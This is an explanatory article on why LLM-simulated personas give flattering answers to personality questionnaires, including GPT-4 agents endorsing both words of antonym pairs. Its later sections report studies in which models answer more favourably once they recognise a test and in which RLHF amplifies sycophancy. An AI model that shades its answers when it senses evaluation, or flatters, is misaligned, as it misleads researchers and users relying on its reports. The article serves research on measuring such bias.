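# Socially desirable responding in generative agents: why they accept opposite trait words as both favourable

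## How language-model agents are given personality questionnaires

Socially desirable responding is the tendency to answer questions about oneself in a way that looks good, whether or not the answer is accurate. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1950s, because most personality tests rely on what respondents say about themselves. In recent years, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and found that they also tend to give flattering answers. A model playing a described character sometimes even rates both a trait word and its negation as accurate, and gives a favourable reason each time, though this may or may not have the same cause.

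### Agents and personas

A generative agent is a language model prompted to act and answer as a described character. The term comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which populated a small simulated town with 25 of them. Each agent began as one paragraph of plain English about a character's occupation and relationships. Software around the model recorded what the character had done, retrieved the relevant entries when something new happened, and turned them into general conclusions and plans for the day. A footnote in the paper describes phrases about agents doing things as "a shorthand for readability" that implies no genuine agency. Likewise, saying that an agent "accepts" a word or "explains" an answer means that the model has produced text of that kind.

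Questionnaire studies usually need much less machinery. The researcher puts a description of the character, called a persona, into the prompt and adds a question. Some personas are bare lists of age, sex and region, others are sets of trait words, short biographies or whole interview transcripts. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the biographies, each with a name, an age, an occupation, some hobbies, two favourable facts and one unfavourable fact. One of the briefest belongs to a young personal trainer. Condensed and slightly reworded, with one adjective filled in, the prompt runs:

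> You are a character in a simulation. Stay in character. Your biography: Lee Scott, aged 18, personal trainer. Enjoys fitness, nutrition and sport outdoors. Motivated and disciplined, but can be overly competitive.
>
> How well does the word "punctual" describe you? Begin with one of nine ratings, from "Extremely Inaccurate" to "Extremely Accurate", then explain your choice.

The biography has no information about whether Lee Scott is punctual, so the model has to infer it. Mercer and colleagues concluded that the model does this largely from stereotypes, for instance by portraying software engineers as introverts.

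### Why researchers question simulated people

Researchers call a set of such agents a silicon sample when it stands in for a sample of people. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) lists several advantages, including lower cost, faster data collection, access to groups that are small or hard to recruit, and the chance to try out a new questionnaire before giving it to people. The last use is the most demanding because a test developer would be choosing and discarding questions based on simulated answers.

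How closely the answers resemble those of real people depends a good deal on the persona. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated each of 1,052 American adults and compared each simulation with the person it copied. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, personality scores from simulations built on demographic facts alone correlated at 0.73 with the participants' own scores. Adding a two-hour interview and answers to other survey questions raised the correlation to 0.86. When the participants retook the test two weeks later, their scores correlated at 0.95 with their earlier ones.

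Those correlations could hide a flattering bias, because they would not change if every simulated person came out one point more agreeable than the original. Detecting it requires comparing averages, and there the richer personas closed only about half of the gap between demographic simulations and the real participants. Averages are also central to opinion polling. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that surveys of "digital twins", simulated counterparts of survey respondents, estimated the public mood poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

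### Trait words and the dimensions of personality

The simplest personality questionnaire is a list of adjectives that respondents rate for how accurately each describes them. It is based on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that people coin words for the differences between them that matter in everyday life. A long enough list of trait words should therefore cover most of those differences. Researchers ask many people to rate themselves on every word and look for ratings that correlate. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves sociable. Factor analysis, a statistical method, then summarises these correlations as a handful of underlying dimensions.

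Two sets of dimensions dominate the work on language models:

- The Big Five are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and distress).
- HEXACO has six: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience.

The HEXACO model draws heavily on a 2004 study by Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and Lewis Goldberg, who analysed 310 people's ratings of themselves on 1,710 English adjectives. Mercer and colleagues repeated the study with 310 agents instead of people.

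Most working questionnaires use statements instead of single words, and they have far fewer items. The standard HEXACO inventory, developed by Lee and Ashton, comes in versions of 60, 100 and 200 items. Their *HEXACO-PI-R Materials for Researchers* recommends the 100-item version for most research, which nearly all undergraduates finish within 20 minutes. An agent can answer the same statements in the same way, with one statement per prompt.

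### Opposite items and agree bias

Some respondents tend to agree with questionnaire items whatever their content, which psychologists call agree bias or acquiescence. If every item described a conscientious person, such a respondent would appear very conscientious. Test developers therefore include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement lowers the trait score.

The ten-item short form of the Big Five Inventory has a convenient pair. *TUX* (2026), a study of tacit understanding between people and AI agents, lists its items, which include "does a thorough job" and "tends to be lazy". Both concern conscientiousness, and respondents rate both from 1 to 5. Before averaging, the scorer turns the second rating round by subtracting it from 6, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4. On a nine-point scale the scorer would subtract from 10. Three invented respondents show the effect:

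| Respondent | "Does a thorough job" | "Tends to be lazy" | "Lazy" after reversal | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly conscientious, answers accurately | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average in fact, wants to look good | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Reversal moves the score of a person who agrees with everything to the middle of the scale. A person who is truly middling on both items also scores 3, so the researcher has to compare the two raw ratings to tell whether the answers were careless. Reversal also does not correct the score of the respondent in the last row, whose flattering answers to "thorough" and "lazy" are consistent because one word is a compliment and the other an insult.

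A list of adjectives contains similar checks wherever it includes an antonym pair, two words that people treat as opposites, such as "kind" and "unkind". A respondent who rates "kind" 8 out of 9 should rate "unkind" near 2. The check works only if the person or program doing the rating also uses the two words as opposites.

### Socially desirable responding

In 1953 the psychologist Allen Edwards compared ratings of how desirable various questionnaire items were with how often people said the items were true of themselves. Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015) recount in *A model of "substance" and "evaluation" in person judgments* that the two correlated very strongly, meaning that the average person claims the good traits and denies the bad ones. In 1968 Norman Anderson found that most everyday words for describing people are clearly positive or negative, so a questionnaire made of such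 words can hardly avoid inviting this kind of answer.

Edwards's correlation does not prove that anyone was distorting. Most people may simply be honest more often than they are dishonest, in which case the desirable answer is also the accurate one. To keep these apart, Leising and colleagues write a rating as a sum of three parts, which in simplified notation is

Y = t × T + a × A + E

Here Y is the rating, T is what the person being rated is actually like on the trait, A is how favourably the rater views that person, and E is random error. The weights t and a depend on the item. The weight t is large when the item picks up real differences between people, and a is strongly positive for a compliment, strongly negative for an insult and near zero for a neutral word. When a version of the equation was fitted to about 80,000 ratings, liking the person raised the ratings on desirable items and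 lowered them on undesirable ones, even after allowing for what the person was like. In a self-rating, A is the respondent's opinion of himself or herself.

Most later work on why people give flattering answers uses a distinction drawn by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus. According to Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*, he separated impression management from self-deception in 1984. In impression management, people shade their answers for an audience, as a job applicant might, while in self-deception they believe their flattering answers. The test publisher's description, MHS's *PDS™ French Edition*, calls the second kind "honest but inflated self-descriptions". Paulhus's questionnaire has 40 items, and UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives an example of each kind. The self-deception item is "I am a completely rational person", which few people could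 truthfully agree with. The impression management item is "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke", which is suspicious to deny.

The distinction doesn't carry over easily to a language model, because both halves depend on what the respondent believes, and one also depends on what the respondent intends. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, avoid this difficulty by treating questionnaire scores as response tendencies under standardised prompts and making no claim about inner dispositions. For a model, then, socially desirable responding means a pattern in the answers and implies no motive. On the Big Five, higher scores are generally desirable for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and lower scores for neuroticism.

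### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. One form of consistency is over time, as when Park and colleagues tested their participants twice. Another is between items that should measure the same thing, and the usual statistic for that is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

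If the items rise and fall together, the variance of the total score is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, the two are equal and alpha is zero. Alpha also rises with the number of items. Ten equally variable items with an average correlation of only 0.3 give an alpha of about 0.81, while two such items give 0.46. Alpha can be negative when items correlate negatively, as they do if the scorer forgets to reverse "tends to be lazy".

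A measure is valid if it measures what its users say it measures, and high reliability does not guarantee this. If every item on a scale has a t of zero in the equation above, so that none reflects anything about the person, but each has a large positive a, the answers will still agree with one another because they all express the same favourable view, and alpha will be high. Researchers therefore also check whether two different tests of the same trait agree (convergent validity) and whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts (part of construct validity). Milano and Marocco point out that a silicon sample can match human averages on every item and still fail such checks, because the items do not vary together as they do in people.

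It is also hard to say what an agent should have answered. Park and colleagues could ask the real person, and Okada and colleagues wrote their personas from target scores fixed in advance. But a character like Lee Scott exists only as a few lines of biography, so there is often nothing to compare a rating with.

Antonym pairs partly address this problem by testing an agent's answers against each other. "Impressionable" and "unimpressionable" should not both be accurate descriptions of Lee Scott, for example. Yet some of the agents that Mercer and colleagues questioned accepted both words, explaining the first as openness to new ideas and the second as steadfastness. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own, and a person might well say the same. But when an agent gives both, a researcher cannot tell whether the character is easily influenced, or why the model agreed twice.

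## The study that found agents accepting both of two opposite words

Mercer and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London tested whether GPT-4 agents could replace the 310 people in Ashton, Lee and Goldberg's study of personality adjectives. As a side check, they compared each agent's ratings of opposite words to see whether it stayed in character through a very long questionnaire. The agents did so on most pairs, but on a few pairs most of them gave answers that seem to contradict each other.

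### Building and questioning the agents

GPT-4 both wrote the biographies and played the characters. For the main population, PopCensus, Mercer and colleagues supplied each character's occupation and GPT-4 filled in the rest. Ages ran from 16 to 60, and an occupation could be unpaid, such as student or stay-at-home mother. A less carefully built population, PopProfessional, came from a similar prompt that said "profession" instead of "occupation". This small change produced a much narrower group, with 83 different occupations. It included 20 architects, 20 entrepreneurs and 15 graphic designers.

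Each of the 310 agents in PopCensus rated 1,710 adjectives, for a total of about 530,000 ratings. Every rating had its own prompt, with no place for earlier answers, so GPT-4 would not have seen its rating of "impressionable" when rating "unimpressionable". A person working through a list can remember an earlier answer or look back at it. The ratings from an agent such as Lee Scott were more like answers from 1,710 copies of that agent, each rating one word.

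### A personality structure that partly matched HEXACO

Factor analysis of the ratings produced a recognisable personality structure. Mercer and colleagues tried solutions with up to 12 factors and preferred the ten-factor solution, which had the highest average Cronbach's alpha (0.73). Its factors accounted for 22.5% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 20.2% in the human study. The first was dishonesty, led by "sly", "sneaky" and "deceptive". Emotionality, a single dimension in HEXACO, split into three factors, one of which mainly separated "womanly" and "feminine" from "gentlemanlike" and "masculine". Two more factors, which Mercer and colleagues named Unheroic and Unartistic, had no clear counterpart in HEXACO.

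The same agents also answered the 100-item HEXACO inventory. The absolute correlations between their adjective and inventory scores were 0.93 for conscientiousness and 0.87 for agreeableness, but only 0.45 for openness, with an average of 0.76 over the six dimensions. (The signs depend on which end of a factor gives it its name.) GPT-4 therefore portrayed most characters in much the same way on two quite different tests, though it could have done so by applying the same stereotype twice.

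Mercer and colleagues then had three other models play the same characters on the inventory. The average correlation with GPT-4's adjective ratings was 0.75 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.72 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 0.22 for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2. None of these models rated the adjectives, so the study's results on opposite words all come from GPT-4.

### How the consistency score works

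Mercer and colleagues checked how closely the agents' ratings mirrored each other on 342 antonym pairs, using a consistency score that runs from 0 to 1. A mismatch of one step on the nine-point scale gives 0.875 and a mismatch of two steps gives 0.75. If 1 stands for "Extremely Inaccurate" and 9 for "Extremely Accurate", this formula produces both values:

consistency = 1 − |r₁ + r₂ − 10| / 8

Here r₁ and r₂ are the ratings of the two words. Perfectly mirrored ratings add up to 10. The sum can be at most 8 away from that, when both ratings are 1 or both are 9, and the score is then 0. The formula is a reconstruction from the reported values, and Mercer and colleagues may have calculated the score differently. It works out as follows for some possible answers:

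| Rating of the word | Rating of its opposite | Sum | Consistency score | Meaning of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 | Accepts one word and denies the other |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 0.25 | Accepts both |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | Denies both |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | Neutral on both |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 0.75 | Weakly accepts both |

Accepting both words (double endorsement) gets the same score as denying both (double denial), so a low score shows that the ratings conflict but not whether the agent accepted or denied both. Two neutral ratings get a perfect score even though they reveal nothing about the character. An agent that calls both words "Slightly Accurate" scores 0.75, which Mercer and colleagues count as strong consistency, so the score would miss weaker cases of double endorsement.

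An agent that picked both ratings at random would score about 0.63 on average under this formula. A pair of words that averages well below 0.63 scores worse than chance, which means the agents tended to rate the two words alike.

High scores are harder to interpret. If GPT-4 had every character, including the bullies, answer as extremely kind and not at all unkind, every agent would score 1 on that pair even though the answers were badly distorted. The score can detect flattery only when both words in a pair are flattering.

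### Obscure words and gendered words

Scores for individual pairs ranged from 0.06 to 0.99, with 83% of pairs at 0.75 or more and about 58 pairs below that. Mercer and colleagues discuss five pairs on which the agents were inconsistent. Depending on the pair, they attribute the inconsistency to obscure vocabulary, rigid ideas about gender or favourable reinterpretation.

The pair "derogatory" and "underogatory" had the lowest score, 0.06. More than 80% of the agents rated both words "Extremely Inaccurate". Mercer and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had misunderstood "underogatory". The Oxford English Dictionary's only evidence for the word is a 1659 text by the natural philosopher Robert Boyle. An agent that recognised only "derogatory" within "underogatory" would have had reason to deny that the word described it.

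Goldberg's list of 1,710 adjectives has many such words. Condon, Coughlin and Weston (2022), in *Personality Trait Descriptors*, found that 483 of them were not among the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of contemporary American English. Many were obscure because of a prefix, as in "unstudious" or "overtrusting". This matters for a test of antonyms because adding "un-" to a common word can easily produce an opposite that almost nobody uses.

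People have trouble with difficult antonyms too. *The prediction of semantic consistency in self-descriptions* (1985) reports an experiment in which people described themselves with 191 adjectives, including sets of synonyms and antonyms.

Some participants, chosen at random, saw a dictionary definition beside each word. They answered more consistently than those who saw only the words, especially on the difficult antonyms. Yet consistency varied just as widely from pair to pair, so vocabulary only partly explained why participants answered some pairs inconsistently. Mercer and colleagues' prompt had no definitions.

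The pair with the second-lowest score, 0.289, was "ladylike" and "unladylike". Of the 200 agents that answered inconsistently, 199 were male characters that rated both words "Extremely Inaccurate". Female characters showed the same pattern with "manly" and "unmanly". The figures for "ladylike" and "unladylike" fit the reconstructed formula well. If all 200 inconsistent agents scored 0, the other 110 would have to average about 0.81 to produce the reported score, which is close to the average of 0.812 over all agents and pairs.

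Mercer and colleagues took this as a sign of rigid, binary ideas about gender in the model, and noted that "assertive" and "unassertive" scored much higher, at 0.838. But the male characters' answers may not be mistaken. People seldom call a man unladylike, so a man who rates the word as inaccurate may only mean that it doesn't apply to him, which the scale had no separate option for.

### Impressionable and unimpressionable

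The two lowest scores come from double denial. With "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", which scored 0.309, the agents accepted both words. They explained that an impressionable character was a willing learner and that an unimpressionable one held firm against pressure. Mercer and colleagues call it positive reframing when an agent gives each of two opposite words a favourable sense. They saw something similar with "docile" and "indocile", and took it as support for Petrov and colleagues' earlier finding that generative agents tend to give socially desirable answers.

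An average score of 0.309 is far too low for a few odd agents to explain. Under the reconstructed formula, at most 41% of the agents can have scored 0.75 or more, because a larger share would have raised the average above 0.309. So at least 183 of the 310 agents must have missed a mirrored answer by three steps or more. But some of them may have denied both words, and Mercer and colleagues don't report how many accepted both or how many gave favourable explanations.

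They also give only two pairs as examples of reframing. About 58 pairs fell below 0.75, so two examples don't show whether reframing is the main cause of inconsistency or affects only a handful of words. They don't say how often people accept both words of these pairs, either. That comparison may be possible, since the 310 people in the original HEXACO study also rated 1,710 adjectives. Without it, the result shows that GPT-4's agents were inconsistent on "impressionable", but not that they were more inconsistent than people.

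### The rating came before the explanation

The evidence for reframing comes from the agents' explanations of their ratings, but Mercer and colleagues weakened it by instructing GPT-4 to give the rating first. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. By the time GPT-4 began to explain how "impressionable" fitted a character, it had already rated the word, say, "Very Accurate", and the explanation had to agree with that rating.

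The favourable reading may therefore be a justification for the rating rather than its cause. If GPT-4 simply tended to agree with any adjective it was given, it would rate "impressionable" as accurate and then have to explain the rating, and openness to new ideas is a natural explanation. The same would happen with "unimpressionable" in a separate prompt. The two explanations would look the same as those Mercer and colleagues found, even though nothing like a wish to look good had influenced the ratings.

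Reframing could still be the cause. The computation that produces the first word of an answer draws on the biography and the adjective, and it may already favour the adjective's flattering sense. But an explanation written after the answer can't show whether it did.

### What the biographies contributed

Averaged over all pairs, the agents' scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. Mercer and colleagues compared these scores with the length of the biographies, measured by the number of characters in the hobbies and personality facts. Agents with longer biographies were generally more consistent and varied less. Lee Scott, who had one of the briefest biographies, was among the least consistent. Maggie Dupont, a 34-year-old pet carer who is patient and kind but sometimes tricks people into doing what she wants, was among the most consistent. Mercer and colleagues suggest that a richer biography gives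 the model more to base its answers on, and they recommend writing detailed ones.

The recommendation is sensible, but the effect is small. The least and most consistent agents differ by 0.10, which is less than one step on the nine-point scale for an average pair. Mercer and colleagues also compared different characters rather than varying the length of one character's biography, so something else about the characters could explain the difference. Maggie's biography is detailed, but little of it bears on whether she is impressionable.

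More detail in the persona might even do some harm. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested 37 models as simulated survey respondents, suggests that a model may reduce a detailed persona to one general direction, such as "hardworking", and then answer similarly worded items alike even when they measure different things. This hypothesis comes from reading the models' responses to work questionnaires. If it also holds for adjectives, it would likely affect "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", because the two words look so similar.

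The biographies also had a flattering slant. Each was meant to include a negative fact, but in PopProfessional these facts tended to be mild, such as "bad time management" or trouble with work-life balance. Factor analysis of that population produced no honesty-humility dimension. When Mercer and colleagues corrected this for PopCensus, GPT-4 produced a wider range of faults, and dishonesty became the first factor. Some of the faults still came with an excuse; for example, Maggie manipulates people "especially if it benefits the animals under her care".

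In PopProfessional, every agent gave the same rating to 44 adjectives, most of them words for serious faults, such as "sadistic", "fraudulent" and "treacherous". Mercer and colleagues think the agents rejected these words because developers train such traits out of commercial models. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the biographies are mild. A character whose worst fault is bad time management probably isn't treacherous, so an agent that denies being treacherous is playing the character correctly. In PopCensus, the more varied population, only seven adjectives received the same rating from every agent, as one would expect if the mild biographies were partly responsible for the pattern.

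The list of 44 also includes both "adulterous" and "unadulterous". If the agents rejected every word on it, as Mercer and colleagues' explanation implies, then the whole population denied both opposites. A wish to look good would explain why they denied being "adulterous", but hardly why they denied being "unadulterous".

### Whether newer models do the same

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old. No published study seems to have repeated the antonym test on a current model using personas and a separate rating for each word, although several have run similar tests.

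In *Designing AI-Agents with Personalities*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave agents personas written from a Big Five questionnaire and had them rate themselves on the Mini-Markers, a short list of trait adjectives. Agents running on newer models answered more like people with matching personalities, though finer patterns, such as which adjectives belonged to which factor, sometimes differed. It is plausible that newer models also handle antonyms somewhat better, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether agents accept opposite words.

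Studies of reverse-keyed statements give more reason to expect that the problem persists. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models' trait scores from ordinary items with their scores from reverse-keyed items. The two should agree once the scorer reverses the second set, but they often produced different profiles. Trouble with negation did not explain the gap, because the correlations between the two kinds of item hardly changed when the researchers left out reverse-keyed items containing a negation from a 300-item Big Five test. This is relevant to words like "unimpressionable" because it suggests that models can contradict themselves even when an item contains no "un-" or "not". *Plausible but Not Valid* found a smaller problem among its simulated respondents, whose answers matched human ones only slightly less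 well on reverse-keyed items.

The largest recent study of opposite trait words used a format that rules out double endorsement. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate themselves without personas on 464 pairs of opposite traits. Each pair formed a single scale from 0 to 100, with one trait at 0 and its opposite at 100, so a model could not accept both. If a model would have called itself both impressionable and unimpressionable in separate questions, the nearest answer on this scale was 50, which Prama and colleagues defined as neutrality or balance. The study therefore can't show whether newer models would still accept both words if asked about each separately.

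## The view that agents give socially desirable answers

Mercer and colleagues treated double endorsement as further evidence that generative agents give socially desirable answers. On this view, GPT-4 accepted both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" because it tends to portray a character favourably and each word has a flattering sense. The direct evidence is the two antonym pairs they described. There is much more evidence on desirable answering in general, mostly average scores on ordinary questionnaires.

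### Which opposites flattery would affect

If GPT-4 flattered its characters throughout, one might expect contradictions on most antonym pairs, yet 83% of the pairs had high consistency scores. The equation by Leising and colleagues explains why this is no objection. Suppose the ratings run from −4 to +4 instead of from 1 to 9, so that mirrored ratings add up to 0. If two words are exact opposites, the character's actual level on the trait (T) raises one rating as much as it lowers the other. It therefore drops out of the sum, which leaves

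Y₁ + Y₂ = (a₁ + a₂) × A + error

"Kind" is a compliment and "unkind" is an insult of about equal strength, so a₁ and a₂ also cancel. Socially desirable responding makes the ratings conflict only when a₁ + a₂ is well above zero, as it would be if both words had a favourable sense.

On the original nine-point scale, accurate ratings for an invented character who is slightly impressionable and slightly kind might be 6 for "impressionable" and 4 for "unimpressionable". If flattery adds two points to each, they become 8 and 6, and the character accepts both words. Accurate ratings of 6 for "kind" and 4 for "unkind" would become 8 and 2, because flattery raises the first and lowers the second.

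The separate prompts would have made contradictions more likely. A job applicant who exaggerates has to keep their answers consistent, but GPT-4's first flattering answer could not affect its second.

### How preference training could produce flattering answers

The usual explanation begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure used to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Human raters compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate program that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. If raters prefer agreeable, inoffensive text, the chatbot will produce more of it. For this to explain why agents endorse both of two opposite trait words, the model must also respond to a questionnaire as an evaluation, where the agreeable answer is the flattering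 one, and interpret each word in its favourable sense.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the first step makes a behaviour more common. Their subject is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, but their basic result holds for any behaviour. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

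new probability = old probability × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the training, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If each answer either shows a behaviour or doesn't, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when e^(βr) is higher on average for answers that show it than for answers that don't. The size of the change also depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the behaviour's original probability, so training changes little if the model was already nearly certain to show the behaviour or nearly certain not to.

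For trait words, this result suggests that training would most affect answers about ambiguous words. As an invented example, suppose training multiplies the odds of a favourable answer by e, or about 2.7. A model that gave the favourable answer half the time would then give it 73% of the time, but one that gave it 1% of the time would rise only to 2.7%. A model is more likely to be undecided about "impressionable" than about "treacherous". However, human raters probably seldom compare answers to personality questionnaires, so any reward for accepting "impressionable" would have to carry over from other kinds of text.

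Reward models give high scores to pleasant words in some settings. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. But a pleasant word is also the right kind of answer to that question. The reward models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, but a negatively framed question reversed this. The scores depend on how a word fits the question, so we can't tell from them whether a reward model would favour calling a character impressionable.

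Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave six small open models the same questionnaire before and after this kind of training. The trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, though conscientiousness and extraversion showed no clear change. But the training combined several methods, including learning from written examples of good answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human preferences. The models also described themselves by default rather than answering from a biography.

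Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, suggested that the effect grows as newer models learn from text that earlier chatbots helped to write. They pooled published Big Five scores for 31 models released between 2020 and 2025 and found that an index of desirability, from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.047 a year. Oddly, the index counts extraversion as undesirable, but counting it as desirable would only reduce the rise to about 0.042 a year. A bigger problem is that newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, such as size and general ability, so the trend is weak evidence that training on such text is the cause.

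### Petrov's simulated people

The earlier finding that Mercer and colleagues cited comes from *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024). Petrov and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two kinds of persona. The 150 generic personas each consisted of four or five short sentences from PersonaChat, a collection of character descriptions written for dialogue research. The 1,000 demographic personas gave the age, sex, occupation, income and similar details of real people who had taken a BBC personality survey. Each persona answered 104 items, one per prompt, from the Big Five Inventory and from scales for mood, aggression and creativity.

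With demographic personas, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers leaned towards the desirable end of all five traits. They clustered around 2 and 4 on the five-point scale, so the models usually claimed good traits and denied bad ones without going to extremes. With generic personas, GPT-4's answers were distributed much more like real people's, while GPT-3.5 mostly answered 3.

Reliability also depended on the persona. With generic personas, Cronbach's alpha reached the usual minimum of 0.70 on all 13 subscales for GPT-4 and on 11 for GPT-3.5. With demographic personas, it reached that level on only four subscales for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5. The skew may be part of the reason, because if nearly every character gives a 4 to the desirable items, the characters differ too little for their answers to correlate across items.

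Petrov and colleagues also compared each demographic persona with the real person's scores. The average error was about 0.6 points on the five-point scale and tended to be larger for people who were less agreeable, less conscientious or more neurotic. They suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning had made the models more congenial. However, a model that portrays everyone as agreeable will be most wrong about disagreeable people for any cause of the skew, so this pattern doesn't show what the cause is.

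The study supports Mercer and colleagues' interpretation less than their citation suggests. GPT-4 answered most like people when it was given generic personas. Mercer and colleagues' biographies, which include hobbies and personality facts, resemble those personas more than they resemble lists of demographic details. Petrov and colleagues also did not examine whether the characters accepted opposite words.

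Later work has found the same skew in simulated opinion surveys. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, created 5,441 demographic profiles to match an American election survey and had three models, GPT-4.1-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1, answer ten of its questions. The answers still leaned towards the socially approved options. But on every question with a clear desirable option, that option was also the more left-leaning one, so a political slant in the models could have produced much the same result.

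### Recognising a personality test

The evidence that models respond to being evaluated comes mainly from Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of items in each prompt. Every prompt started a new session, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. Twenty statements about parties, tidiness and worry are easier to recognise as a personality test than a single statement about parties.

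GPT-4's scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction as the number of items increased:

| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

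A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. A rise of 1.2 standard deviations would take an average person past almost 90% of the population. Going from one item to ten shifted scores by 1.06 standard deviations in GPT-4 and 0.98 in Llama 3, but only 0.62 in Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 in Llama 2.

To check whether the models recognised the test, Salecha and colleagues showed them a few items and asked where these came from. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2, an older Google model, did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. In another test, they told GPT-4 that it was completing a personality survey. With one item per prompt, this made its answers more desirable by about as much as showing it five items at once. This is the best evidence that recognition matters, because the prompt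 revealed the purpose without adding any items.

The shift was about as large with paraphrased items, which makes it unlikely that the models were repeating memorised answers, and the order of the items made little difference. The most informative control changed how the items were keyed. The average shift fell from 0.76 points on the five-point scale when agreement with every item counted towards a higher trait score to 0.37 points when every item was reverse-keyed.

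If the models had only become more inclined to agree, the reverse-keyed version should have moved their scores in the opposite direction. Assuming agreement adds to the shift in the first version and subtracts the same amount in the second, averaging the two shifts cancels its effect and leaves a shift of about 0.57 points towards desirable answers. This estimate is rough because the reverse-keyed items contained negations, which could have affected the answers in other ways. But it suggests that desirability accounts for more of the shift than agreement does.

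Newer models seem to need even fewer clues. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models which dimension each item on four well-known questionnaires measured. The models scored 0.94 out of 1 on average, and GPT-5 was almost perfect. GPT-5 could also choose answers to reach a target score with an average error of 0.1 points. Okada and colleagues found that nine recent models gave much more flattering answers when instructed to look good than when instructed to be honest. These results show what models can do on request, but not whether the same knowledge affects their answers when nobody asks them to use it.

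O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, extended the one-item comparison to simulated patients. Four models, including GPT-4o and o1, played "a random member of the public" and answered questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle, either one question at a time or all at once. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models gave healthier and more respectable answers when they saw all the questions at once. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o mini reported more drinking.

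The scores themselves make this harder to interpret as flattery. On the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, the four models averaged between 13.5 and 17.5 when they saw one question at a time. Scores that high would indicate at least moderate depression in a random member of the public, whereas the average in a large German survey was about 3. When the models saw the complete questionnaire, their averages fell to between 5.6 and 11.2, which is more desirable but also more realistic. O'Malley acknowledges that a longer prompt might change the answers for other reasons, for example by making the context more clinical.

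Mercer and colleagues obtained the antonym result by asking about one adjective at a time. In Salecha and colleagues' study, GPT-4's scores were much closer to the middle of the scale when each prompt contained only one item. If models must recognise a personality test to give socially desirable answers, Mercer and colleagues' format should have kept this bias weak. But their prompt may have revealed its purpose, since a trait word followed by a scale from "Extremely Inaccurate" to "Extremely Accurate" looks very much like a personality test. Petrov and colleagues also found desirable answers with one item per prompt, so a long list of items is not necessary to produce them.

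### What newer comparisons with people found

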